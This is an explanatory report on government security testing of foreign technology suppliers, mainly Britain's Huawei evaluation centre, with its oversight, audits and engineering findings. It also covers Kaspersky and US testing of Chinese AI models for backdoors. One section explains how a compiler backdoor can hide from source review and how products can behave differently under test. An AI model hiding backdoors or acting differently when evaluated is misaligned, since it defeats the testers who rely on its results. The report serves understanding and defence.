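# State security testing of foreign technology suppliers: Huawei, Kaspersky and Chinese AI models

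## What does a government judge when it tests a foreign technology supplier?

Governments depend on foreign technology, from telephone network equipment to antivirus programs and AI models. Some governments examine these products, or have others examine them, and publish a verdict on the supplier. A company can lose a national market because of such a verdict, so it matters what the officials tested and what they inferred from other evidence.

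Three cases have produced a long public record. The oldest concerns Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, to examine the Huawei products that British networks used. The laboratory belonged to Huawei's UK company, and a board with a government chair later supervised it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's dealings with HCSEC. The second concerns Kaspersky, a Russian company best known for antivirus software. The United States began removing its products from federal computers in 2017.

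The newest case concerns Chinese AI models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests them. The center was renamed later in 2026, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden means of access) among the center's tasks. Its British counterpart, the government's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests advanced AI models.

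### Three grounds for distrust

Officials who distrust a foreign product may worry about defects, the product's access to users' systems, or the home state's power over the supplier. Published verdicts often mix these concerns, although each requires different evidence.

One thing a government judges is whether a product has defects. A router that still accepts its factory password, for example, has a defect that a tester can find by entering the password and seeing whether it works. The result does not depend on who made the router, and anyone with the same model can repeat the test.

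Access is harder to judge. Even a flawless antivirus program has to read the files on a computer to check them, and it regularly fetches new instructions from its maker. Testers can record which files the program opens and which servers it contacts, but whether that access is too much depends on who runs those servers. The answer can also change after the purchase. The Norwegian computer scientist Lysne (2018) points out in *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* that a maker can alter a device through software updates for as long as the customer uses it. A test covers only the version tested, so the buyer has to trust the maker for the whole life of the product.

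Testing a product cannot reveal how much power the home state has over its supplier. If a Swedish company and a Chinese company made identical routers, every laboratory test would give the same result for both. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2019) still saw a problem with the Chinese router, because Beijing could require the company to install backdoors for eavesdropping or to hand over control of the routers in wartime. The evidence for or against this jurisdiction argument consists of laws, past conduct and estimates of what a government would do. A state may not need the supplier's help. Lysne cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency had manipulated routers made by the American company Cisco to send traffic back to the agency. Lysne found no evidence that Cisco knew.

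In practice officials weigh all these things together. The British government's term for a supplier whose equipment it limits or bars on security grounds is "high-risk vendor". The NCSC (2020), in its advice to network operators, gave five reasons for putting Huawei in that class:

- Huawei already had a large share of the British market.
- The Chinese authorities could use the National Intelligence Law of 2017 to order it to act against British interests.
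- The Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on Britain and would continue to.
- Huawei's engineering and security were of low quality and its processes opaque.
- American sanctions threatened the future supply and reliability of its products.

Only the fourth reason rests mainly on examining Huawei's products and how it builds them. The others could all apply to a company with perfect code.

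### From finding to decision

A government usually reaches a verdict on a supplier in three steps. The first is a technical finding, based on examining or running the product, for example that a base station contains an outdated copy of a software library. The second is a judgement of risk, which adds estimates that laboratory testing cannot provide, such as who might exploit the flaw and how much of the country's traffic passes through the equipment. The third is a political decision, for which ministers are accountable, where the government weighs that risk against cost, delay and relations with other countries.

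Britain kept these steps fairly distinct on paper. HCSEC reported flaws, and its Oversight Board used the findings to judge how much assurance it could give. The Board's *Annual Report 2018* told the National Security Adviser that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. The Adviser's role was then to inform ministers and Parliament. When ministers announced their 5G policy in 2020, they told Parliament that they had asked the NCSC for guidance on how to identify high-risk vendors and what limits to place on them. That guidance was not binding, and the government planned to seek legal powers to enforce such limits.

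No step follows automatically from the one before. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but maintained that continued testing and supervision were the best way to manage the risk. Another government could have ordered a ban based on the same findings.

Elsewhere the public saw much less of the chain. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued a directive, published by its cybersecurity agency CISA as *BOD 17-01*, that named ten Kaspersky products and ordered federal agencies to plan their removal. The directive's only justification is a reference to "the risks presented" by the products. It includes no technical finding and doesn't indicate which ground for distrust the department meant.

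### Why a clean test proves little

Testing can prove that a product has a flaw but not that it has none, because a tester with different tools or more time might find one that the first search missed.

The size of modern software is one reason. Lysne puts most versions of the Windows operating system at several tens of millions of lines of code. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need almost a year to read thirty million. Beneath the operating system is a processor with billions of transistors. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called the scale and complexity of Huawei's products one of the greatest challenges for its analysts, who could not have examined the equipment effectively without automatic scanning tools.

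Counts of flaws can mislead for the same reason, since a country that does no testing will count no flaws. HCSEC found many more flaws in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the rise to better testing and a few especially poor components, and did not think the products as a whole had become worse.

Even if inspectors could read every line of a supplier's source code, they could still miss a backdoor. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the executable code that the machine runs. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system, showed in stages how a backdoor can exist in the executable code while the source code is clean.

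1. It is possible to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, and such a program can carry any amount of extra material along with it.
2. A compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Compilers are often written in the language that they translate, so each version translates the next. Thompson's example was the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer tells the compiler once that the symbol stands for character number 11 and compiles it. After that the number can come out of the source code, because the executable compiler already has it and passes it on.
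3. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the UNIX login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed. Thompson therefore added another alteration, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. Thompson could then delete both from the source code, and every later version would still contain them.

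The login program now had a backdoor that did not appear in the source code of either program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

HCSEC's staff read Huawei's source code, so they also needed proof that the program running in British networks was built from that code, a match engineers call binary equivalence. The Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that end-to-end assurance was impossible without it. But even binary equivalence would not rule out the kind of backdoor Thompson described. If inspectors rebuild the program with the same corrupted compiler the supplier used, the two copies will match, and both will contain the backdoor.

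Lysne reports that specialists have long considered such an attack unlikely, since the attacker would have to corrupt a compiler to break into a system that does not exist yet. But a dishonest supplier controls its own tools, can give suspicious customers clean source code, and needs to tell only a few employees. A simpler version of the attack happened in 2015, when attackers put an altered copy of Apple's programming tool Xcode on a Chinese file-sharing service, and developers who used it unknowingly placed infected apps in Apple's App Store. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure set out in a later PhD dissertation. An attack can also be hidden in a chip. Lysne describes an experiment in which researchers gave an attacker full control of a computer by adding 1,341 logic gates to a chip, while a modern processor has tens of millions.

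A mathematical proof shows that better scanning software cannot close the gap completely. Suppose someone wrote a checker that could determine whether any given program would behave maliciously. An opponent could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, attacks if the result is "harmless", and stops without doing harm if the result is "malicious". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. The proof doesn't rule out tools that catch a great deal of malicious code, and the security industry sells many. But most of the effective ones compare a suspect system with a clean sample, and no clean sample exists when the supplier itself is under suspicion.

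Running the product and watching it also has a weakness, because a product can behave differently under test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with electronics that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases during it. In ordinary driving, the engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Investigators caught the fraud by measuring the exhaust, without analysing the electronics.

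### Careless or planted?

Testers who find a flaw may not be able to tell why it is there. If a missing check lets intruders in, the code looks the same whether a programmer forgot the check or an intelligence service asked for it to be left out. Someone who plants a flaw also has good reason to make it look like a mistake.

Huawei's own rules required its programmers to copy data with "safe" functions, which check that the data will fit into the space set aside for it. In the software of a Huawei 4G base station, HCSEC found several places where the code kept the name of a safe function but redefined it to mean the unsafe one. An auditor would see the safe name while the machine ran the unsafe operation. The Oversight Board thought that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it, and the NCSC did not believe that the defects it had identified came from Chinese state interference.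 This was a judgement about people and motives, because the code alone could not have shown whether the cause was sabotage or bad practice. The distinction mattered less to network operators than one might expect, since a hostile state can exploit an accidental flaw as well as a planted one.

Lysne describes a case in which testing showed what phones did but not whether anyone had meant to spy on Americans. In November 2016 the American security company Kryptowire found that software on several models of Android phone was sending the full contents of users' text messages, along with their contact lists and call histories, to a server in China. The Chinese company that wrote the software said it had made it for a Chinese phone manufacturer, and one of the company's lawyers said the software had been included on phones sold in the United States by mistake.

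### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Programmers don't write these numbers, and no one can read them like source code, so testers learn about a model mainly by giving it tasks and studying its answers.

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send their requests there, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that CAISI assessed in 2026, are open-weight, according to NIST.

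A hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own isolated machines sends no patient data to the developer and receives only the updates it chooses. If its doctors use the developer's app instead, their questions go to the developer's servers, and the worries about access and the home state apply in full. The model's defects, and any behaviour the developer deliberately trained into it, are present in both cases. Testers can examine the same fixed copy of an open-weight model that users run, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it after the test.

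### Three questions for every case

The rigor of a security test depends on what the examiners had access to, whether their methods could support their conclusions, and whether outsiders could check the result.

Politics belongs in the final decision, but it is fair to ask whether it also shaped what officials chose to test and how they described their findings. The question applies particularly to CAISI, which tests foreign models, because NIST has also given it the task of helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

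For defects and access, it is simple to judge whether the government would have treated a domestic supplier the same way, since a default password is as dangerous in an American router as in a Chinese one. The comparison is harder for the jurisdiction argument. One of the NCSC's criteria is whether a supplier is subject to foreign security laws that conflict with British law, and a purely British company could hardly fail it. Suppliers from allied countries are a better comparison for this argument, because their governments also have intelligence services and laws to compel companies.

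## Who ran, paid for and supervised Britain's Huawei evaluation centre?

Huawei owned and funded HCSEC and employed its staff. British intelligence officials vetted those staff, led the choice of their director and approved the list of products they examined. This division of control arose from a contract that officials had allowed to go ahead without telling ministers about the security risk.

### How Huawei entered the network

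In 2003 BT, which ran much of Britain's telephone network, began a £10 billion upgrade and told officials that Huawei wanted to supply some of the equipment. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies and can read secret material, reported in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that officials first concluded they had no legal power to block the deal. The Cabinet Office later acknowledged that a 1984 Act did provide one. Officials had also feared damage to trade and diplomacy, and a compensation claim from BT for hundreds of millions of pounds.

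BT awarded Huawei the contract in December 2005 and began installing the equipment in January 2007. Officials first told a minister about the security concerns in January 2006, when BT wanted help monitoring Huawei's work.

As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government looked for a way to extend the checks that BT and GCHQ were already making. In February 2010 it proposed a security centre to Huawei's UK company, and the centre, HCSEC, opened that November. GCHQ expected the staff to concentrate on updates, where its experts thought someone would be most likely to hide malicious code, and to sample new equipment at random rather than examine every product bound for Britain.

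The centre started slowly. Its staff needed both a product's own code and the platform code to assess the product, and Huawei's headquarters had never let both leave China. The centre downloaded the first platform code in March 2012, more than a year after opening. In January 2013 it had 22 employees. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and only three of the five that bought from Huawei did.

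### The objection in Parliament

The Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for HCSEC and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that Huawei employees did the checking, it objected that "a self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it. It recommended that GCHQ employees take over.

GCHQ defended the arrangement. The director was a former GCHQ deputy director who alone controlled the budget and hiring, and no manager in China decided the technical staff's pay or promotion. As Huawei employees, the staff could also use the company's internal defect database, which outsiders almost never saw, and they had more influence over its engineers than contractors would have had.

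The Committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain against vulnerabilities created on purpose. It also pointed out that GCHQ had compared Huawei's employees with outside contractors, when the alternative was GCHQ's own staff. If using GCHQ's staff proved impossible, the Committee wanted at least to have GCHQ audit the work and the government help select the centre's staff.

The government chose this fallback. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed HCSEC and reported in December 2013. In the published summary, the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Darroch acknowledged an apparent conflict of interest but judged that having Huawei employ the staff was the best way to keep full access to its products, code and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would complicate access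 for anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also face liabilities if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

These practical reasons for letting Huawei's employees do the work don't resolve the Committee's worry that the employees might hold something back. To guard against that, the government relied on security vetting, a stronger role for GCHQ in senior appointments, a yearly audit and an Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014.

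### Ownership, money and staff

HCSEC belonged to Huawei's UK company for its first ten years. The United States put that company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, and the sanctions made HCSEC less productive. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the NCSC therefore agreed to move HCSEC to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on 1 November 2020. Huawei's Chinese parent company still owned HCSEC indirectly.

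HCSEC agreed its budget with Huawei each year. A letter of authority from Huawei allowed HCSEC's managing director to spend the money, hire staff and buy equipment without further permission. GCHQ told the Committee in 2013 that senior Huawei staff sometimes objected to the cost of the government's requirements, but the centre kept growing, from 30 employees at the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* to 39 at the end of 2020.

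All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. The vetting gave the government a veto over every appointment. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that three people HCSEC had hired failed the vetting and had to leave. The requirement also made recruitment difficult. Between April and December 2015, HCSEC received 359 applications, made 12 offers and gained eight employees.

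HCSEC's staff had a career structure separate from Huawei's, though HCSEC matched its grades, salaries and performance marks with Huawei's system twice a year.

The choice of a new managing director in 2015 shows how GCHQ and Huawei shared control. Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed it. A recruitment firm looked for candidates, and GCHQ and Huawei picked three to interview. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired the interview panel. He was joined by GCHQ's Ian Levy and Huawei's global security officer, John Suffolk, a former British civil servant. They chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified the appointment.

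### The Oversight Board

Huawei also had seats on the body that supervised the centre. The 2021 report lists eleven members:

- five officials, from GCHQ, the NCSC, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the department responsible for telecoms;
- three Huawei executives, among them the deputy chair, who sat on the parent company's board, and the UK communications director;
- HCSEC's managing director;
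- one security executive each from BT and Vodafone.

The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ, which chaired it, could make the final decision if the members disagreed. Huawei could therefore argue over a report but not block it. The Board set yearly objectives, commissioned the audit and advised the National Security Adviser, but did not manage HCSEC from day to day. The Adviser passed the Board's report to the National Security Council and informed the Intelligence and Security Committee.

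### From choosing a product to publishing a result

The operators, the NCSC and HCSEC together drew up the list of products to evaluate, ranking them by risk and making sure no single operator dominated the programme. One of the NCSC's technical directors then signed off the list. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Some evaluations covered one product in isolation, while others covered a set of products as an operator had installed them. HCSEC completed ten single-product evaluations and four evaluations of installed sets in 2015, compared with 24 and five in 2020.

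HCSEC reported its results directly to the operators and the NCSC. Huawei's developers also received them so they could fix the flaws. HCSEC could not stop an operator from installing a product. One operator went ahead with a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move to a version that HCSEC would evaluate. The operator had still not upgraded when the Board reported in 2018.

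The public saw only the Board's annual report. The first, in March 2015, mainly covered whether HCSEC was properly run, and The Register (2015) noted that it did not describe the technology or threats its staff investigated. Later reports were much more technical, though the Board meant to publish such detail only when specific problems warranted it. The Board stated in 2016, 2018 and 2021 that there was no confidential annex, so the reports for those years contained its full assessment.

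They did not disclose which equipment HCSEC had evaluated. Asked about the risks of evaluating 5G equipment only after operators had deployed it, the Cabinet Office replied that the operators' commercial plans drove the programme and that further details of what HCSEC had evaluated were commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*). Without those details, an outside engineer could not repeat an evaluation or work out how much of the network HCSEC had covered.

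### The yearly audit

The Board commissioned an annual audit from the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. GCHQ had invited three firms to consider the work in 2014. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same high security clearance as HCSEC's staff. The Board's terms of reference required the chair and Huawei's deputy chair to agree on the auditor.

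The auditors settled the scope, made a preliminary review of HCSEC's controls and then carried out a full examination after the year ended. They looked at budgeting, personnel, purchasing, the planning of evaluations, the reporting of results and Huawei's cooperation. For example, they checked whether HCSEC had spent the budget approved at the start of the year and whether Huawei had delivered equipment on time. They graded problems as high, medium or low priority and added advisory notes on smaller matters.

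No audit produced a major concern. Engadget's *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015) reported a clean result for the first audit, which examined staff clearances, budgeting and bonuses. The second produced four low-priority findings and two advisory notes, one of them about the cleaners. The fourth produced two low-priority findings and two notes, on record keeping and the retention of information for auditors. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the only finding in 2019, also low-priority, was about late deliveries of information and equipment. In 2020 the Board reported that the sixth audit had also found no major concerns.

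The seventh audit, covering 2020, listed four departures from the rules:

- Huawei's letter of authority expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one.
- Three employees still lacked clearance, one of them after more than 12 months, because the pandemic had slowed the vetting.
- HCSEC had not held its monthly programme reviews for much of the year.
- Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late.

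The Board concluded that none of this had harmed HCSEC's independence or its work. However, earlier audits had also found late delivery, and Huawei had not fixed the problem. The expired letter also shows that the managing director's independence depended on powers that Huawei granted and had to renew.

### What the audit could not show

The Board agreed to leave several subjects out of the audit. Ernst & Young did not judge whether a supplier-owned laboratory was a sensible model, which was the Committee's original question. They did not assess the staff's skill or the quality of the testing, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed themselves. They also did not examine who could enter the building or access its computer systems, so a clean audit could not rule out that someone at Huawei was reading the evaluators' files. They did not question the size of the budget.

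In 2017 and 2018 the Board described how Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only a subset of its source code to send to HCSEC. Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017, and HCSEC found that every new package contained more than the old one, so its staff had been working from incomplete code. The audits reported in those two years contained no high or medium finding, although Huawei's cooperation was one of the subjects they covered.

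The other episode concerned the choice of products, which was supposed to be the NCSC's alone. The Board reported in 2021 that a contractual matter, arising from uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill, had limited the NCSC's choice in practice. The Board did not explain the contract, and the auditors did not include the matter among the four departures they listed. In the same report, the Board concluded that the arrangements for HCSEC's independence had worked "robustly and effectively".

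### Did Huawei's money buy a kinder verdict?

The HCSEC Oversight Board's published verdicts were mild at first but became harsher. In its first three reports, up to the *Annual Report 2017*, the Board concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it gave only limited assurance, and in 2019 it published the NCSC's severe criticism of Huawei's engineering. *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment* (Corbett, 2019) reported the Board's conclusion that Huawei had neither fixed the flaws nor committed to fixing them. The 2021 report recorded repairs to particular faults but no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

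Huawei executives sat on the Board throughout, and its members agreed the 2018 and 2021 reports unanimously. Huawei accepted the concerns in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, which quoted the Board's description of British oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world". Harsh reports had some commercial value for Huawei because they made the laboratory more credible to other governments.

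This record is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that staff on Huawei's payroll would hide its failings. The NCSC wrote the most critical passages, but it relied on evidence that HCSEC's staff had gathered. The record is weaker evidence on the Committee's main fear, because the published findings concern careless engineering, and an employee who reports careless code might still keep quiet about a deliberate backdoor. Vetting was the main protection against that, and its results are secret.

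Huawei's control over what the laboratory received was probably a greater weakness than its control of staff pay. Replacing the staff with GCHQ employees would not have solved this problem, because they would also have had to ask Huawei for the code.

### After 2021

The June 2021 report is the last the government is known to have published. The next one was still missing nearly two years later, and City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the decision to withhold it to Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary. If that account is right, a British minister ended the public reporting, rather than Huawei, which paid for the laboratory. The responsible department did not explain the decision. Work was continuing in Banbury, but Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* could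 not establish whether anyone was still writing the reports.

The Oversight Board has since closed. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had said the committee's work was over and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. It is unclear whether HCSEC still operates. In 2021 the NCSC called it essential while Huawei equipment stayed in British networks, but also expected it to receive far fewer new products, because the government had told operators in 2020 to stop buying some of them.

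## What did the centre find in Huawei's equipment?

HCSEC found hundreds of security flaws in Huawei's products and traced many of them to the way the company wrote and assembled its software. The NCSC blamed the flaws on poor engineering, not the Chinese state. The official assessment became more critical in 2018, mainly because HCSEC could not confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks.

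### How the verdict changed

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, which covered work done in 2014, concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". HCSEC had finished five evaluations of single products and four of installed sets, and had sent Huawei's developers more than 100 reports on their code and working practices.

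In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board repeated the verdict, although the evidence was already mixed. Huawei's code had improved over five years but was still "below industry good practice". HCSEC had found some of its flaws with scanning tools that anyone could obtain. Three flaws were serious enough to require action in live networks.

The UK government's summary of the 2017 report gave the same verdict. But the report also described the incomplete deliveries of source code, and it said Huawei's developers could not build the same program twice from the same code, a problem that would soon change the verdict.

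The HCSEC Oversight Board's assessment changed in July 2018, when it said it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Its reasons included that the inspected code could not be matched to the code running on the equipment, and that Huawei used third-party software that its maker would soon stop supporting. In 2019 the Board again gave only limited assurance, this time that the risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". It added that new Huawei products would be difficult to manage safely until the company fixed the problems in its engineering.

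The Board explained in 2019 that "limited assurance" described how far HCSEC's work could help manage risk. The phrase did not mean that British networks had become less safe, and the Board said their security was a matter for operators and other public bodies. Even limited assurance was possible only because HCSEC already knew the installed equipment and its defects well. The NCSC thought it highly likely that products HCSEC had not yet examined would have new problems.

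### Was the inspected code the running code?

A program passes through several steps between the programmer's desk and a telephone network:

1. Programmers write source code, which in a large product fills many thousands of files.
2. A build system selects a version of each file and adds components from other companies and from open-source projects.
3. A compiler translates the files into machine instructions.
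4. Another tool, the linker, joins the pieces into an executable program, called a binary.
5. The supplier releases the binary, and the network operator installs it.

To prove binary equivalence, HCSEC had to repeat the build in Banbury and compare its own binary with the one Huawei had released. The files did not have to match exactly, because an inspector can explain some differences, such as the date that a build may write into the file.

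HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because its code was incomplete. Even with the full code, it still could not repeat the builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board published the reasons in 2019:

- Huawei built its software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still held source code and leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some of its tools were long out of support, and some compilers could turn the same source code into different binaries.
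- Components with the same version number had significantly different contents.
- Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

Suppose HCSEC builds a program twice from the same code and gets two different binaries. If the binary from a British network differs from both, the analysts cannot tell whether someone has altered the program or the compiler has behaved differently again.

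Without a repeatable build, the other checks are much less useful. An analyst who finds no backdoor in the source code cannot be sure that the binary has none. If HCSEC reports a flaw and Huawei corrects the source code, the operator cannot be sure that the correction has reached its network. The problem affects clean results most, because HCSEC could also test the equipment itself, and a flaw found in a running product is real whatever the source code contains.

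Progress towards repeatable builds was slow. Huawei and HCSEC worked on four trial products, but by the 2018 report they could build only one repeatably, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks could not accommodate. In 2018 the Board expected to have repeatable builds of every product by the middle of 2020. A year later, the NCSC and HCSEC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

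The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that HCSEC had since verified eight product builds. This gave good evidence that, for those products, HCSEC had inspected what the networks were running. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised to extend the work to all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

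A verified build also covers only one version of a product. In 2019 HCSEC had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, because Britain's four operators did not all use the same one. Huawei said all the versions came from one global product line. The NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on tests in other countries.

### Seventy copies of one library

In 2018 HCSEC compared two major versions of the software for a Huawei 4G base station. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its engineering improvements, so the comparison tested whether its reforms were working.

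One part of the study concerned OpenSSL, a free software library that many products use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL often handles data that arrives from strangers over a network, so a flaw in it can give an attacker a way in. Its developers publish corrected versions when someone finds a flaw. A well-managed product has one current copy, which the manufacturer can replace. The HCSEC Oversight Board published these counts for the base station:

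| OpenSSL code in the product | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, from 2 OpenSSL versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 OpenSSL versions | 17, from 3 OpenSSL versions |
| Small fragments | From 10 OpenSSL versions | From the same 10 OpenSSL versions |

If a product contains one copy of OpenSSL, an engineer can fix a newly announced flaw by replacing that copy. With 70 full copies, the engineer has to find and replace every one, and missing one leaves the product open to attack. Partial copies are harder to find, since a search for the library's name or version number may miss them. Huawei's programmers had also modified many OpenSSL files, so a standard fix might no longer fit them.

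The drop from 70 full copies of OpenSSL to six was an improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. An attacker could simply have looked these up, although HCSEC's count does not show how many an outsider could have reached.

The cause went beyond one product. When the Board met at Huawei's Shanghai site in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components. The NCSC's experts then chose OpenSSL as an example and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its developers to use an "unmanageable" number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. In a 2013 white paper, Huawei had told customers that a central repository let it manage such components throughout their life cycle.

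### Unsafe memory functions

HCSEC also counted how often the base station's software copied data without checking its length. In older programming languages such as C, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each piece of data. Suppose it reserves space for eight characters of a name and an attacker sends twelve. An unsafe copying function writes all twelve, and the last four overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. If that is the user's login status, the attacker may be able to change it. Other overflows can let an attacker crash the machine or take control of it.

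The safe functions in Huawei's coding rules, mandatory since 2013, prevent this because they also receive the size of the reserved space. HCSEC examined the binary on one of the base station's processing boards, which communicated with untrusted outside connections, and counted the direct calls to each kind of function:

| Type of function | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
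|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a block of data | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Assembling text from parts | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call is not always a vulnerability, because the programmer may have already checked the length. But with around 1,200 such calls, the board's security depended on programmers remembering to check every time.

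The count of safe calls may also be too high. Besides the code that gave unsafe functions safe names, HCSEC found a shortcut that called a safe function but passed it the size of the incoming data as the size of the reserved space. In the example above, the function would compare twelve with twelve, detect no overflow and write twelve characters into a space for eight.

These figures are some of the strongest evidence in the reports, because HCSEC took them from the binary, so they do not depend on a repeatable build, and measured Huawei against the company's own rules. However, they describe only one board in one product, and the NCSC warned that Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another that findings from Britain might not apply to its products elsewhere.

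### The ageing operating system

Many of the circuit boards in Huawei's equipment in Britain ran an old operating system from another company. On a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, the NCSC found that Huawei was not properly controlling some of the outside software in its products. Support for important parts of that software would end in 2020, although Huawei had promised to maintain many of the products for longer.

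The system's design was a problem too. A modern operating system gives each program its own memory and limits what the program may do, so an attacker who breaks into a program that collects statistics should not be able to reach the program that carries calls. Huawei's supplier had designed the old system so that all programs shared one memory and ran as one user. A flaw in any program could therefore expose everything else running on the same board.

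The problem had no easy remedy. Huawei bought extended support from the supplier, which would provide corrections but could not change the design. It also proposed moving to its own operating system, based on Linux. The NCSC at first lacked the evidence to judge that system, and later found that Huawei's plans for maintaining it were unsustainable. Some boards also needed replacing because they were not powerful enough to run a newer system.

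Work in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC had identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board in 2021, they updated or replaced another 35% during 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to fix. The Board called this progress "remarkable" during a pandemic, since engineers often had to visit the equipment in person. Its figures are slightly flattering, though, because it did not state whether operators had removed the unsupported boards.

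### A vulnerability of national significance

From 2012 HCSEC normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It made an exception in 2019 for a vulnerability that the HCSEC Oversight Board said was serious enough to have national significance. The Board disclosed that in such cases Huawei might not receive full details until Britain had assessed the danger and protected its networks. It did not name the product, describe the flaw or say how long the delay lasted.

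The same report describes critical vulnerabilities that HCSEC found in 2019 in Huawei's fixed access products, which connect homes and offices to the network. The Board did not say whether these included the nationally significant one. Code that handled messages from users was especially poor, and the old operating system increased the danger. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the risk.

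Huawei fixed the flaws on time but in doing so introduced another major problem, a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC ordered Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely. Huawei rewrote some of it, and by the end of 2020 it had fixed all the vulnerabilities in this group.

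The episode supports the Board's argument that bad engineering has practical consequences. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain, but it warned that an attacker with enough access could use such flaws to read users' traffic, change the equipment's settings or stop part of a network from working. Most operators had made an attack harder by designing their networks to keep outsiders away from this kind of equipment.

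### Counting the vulnerabilities

The Board gave only a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities HCSEC found. In 2015 the average per product was about the same as in 2014. In 2018 HCSEC reported "several hundred" vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC considered this broadly in line with previous years, since HCSEC had completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 in 2017. The number rose significantly in 2019, partly because of better testing, and HCSEC completed 42 evaluations that year. The Board gave no figure for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the work.

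Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, criticised this way of reporting in Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report*. He called "several hundred vulnerabilities and issues" a meaningless statement, since it could refer to one minor vulnerability and several hundred spelling mistakes. He asked how serious the problems were, how much effort it had taken to find them, how the total compared with earlier years and with American suppliers such as Cisco, and whether Huawei agreed with the findings. He also asked whether HCSEC had caught a Huawei vulnerability that Microsoft had recently disclosed.

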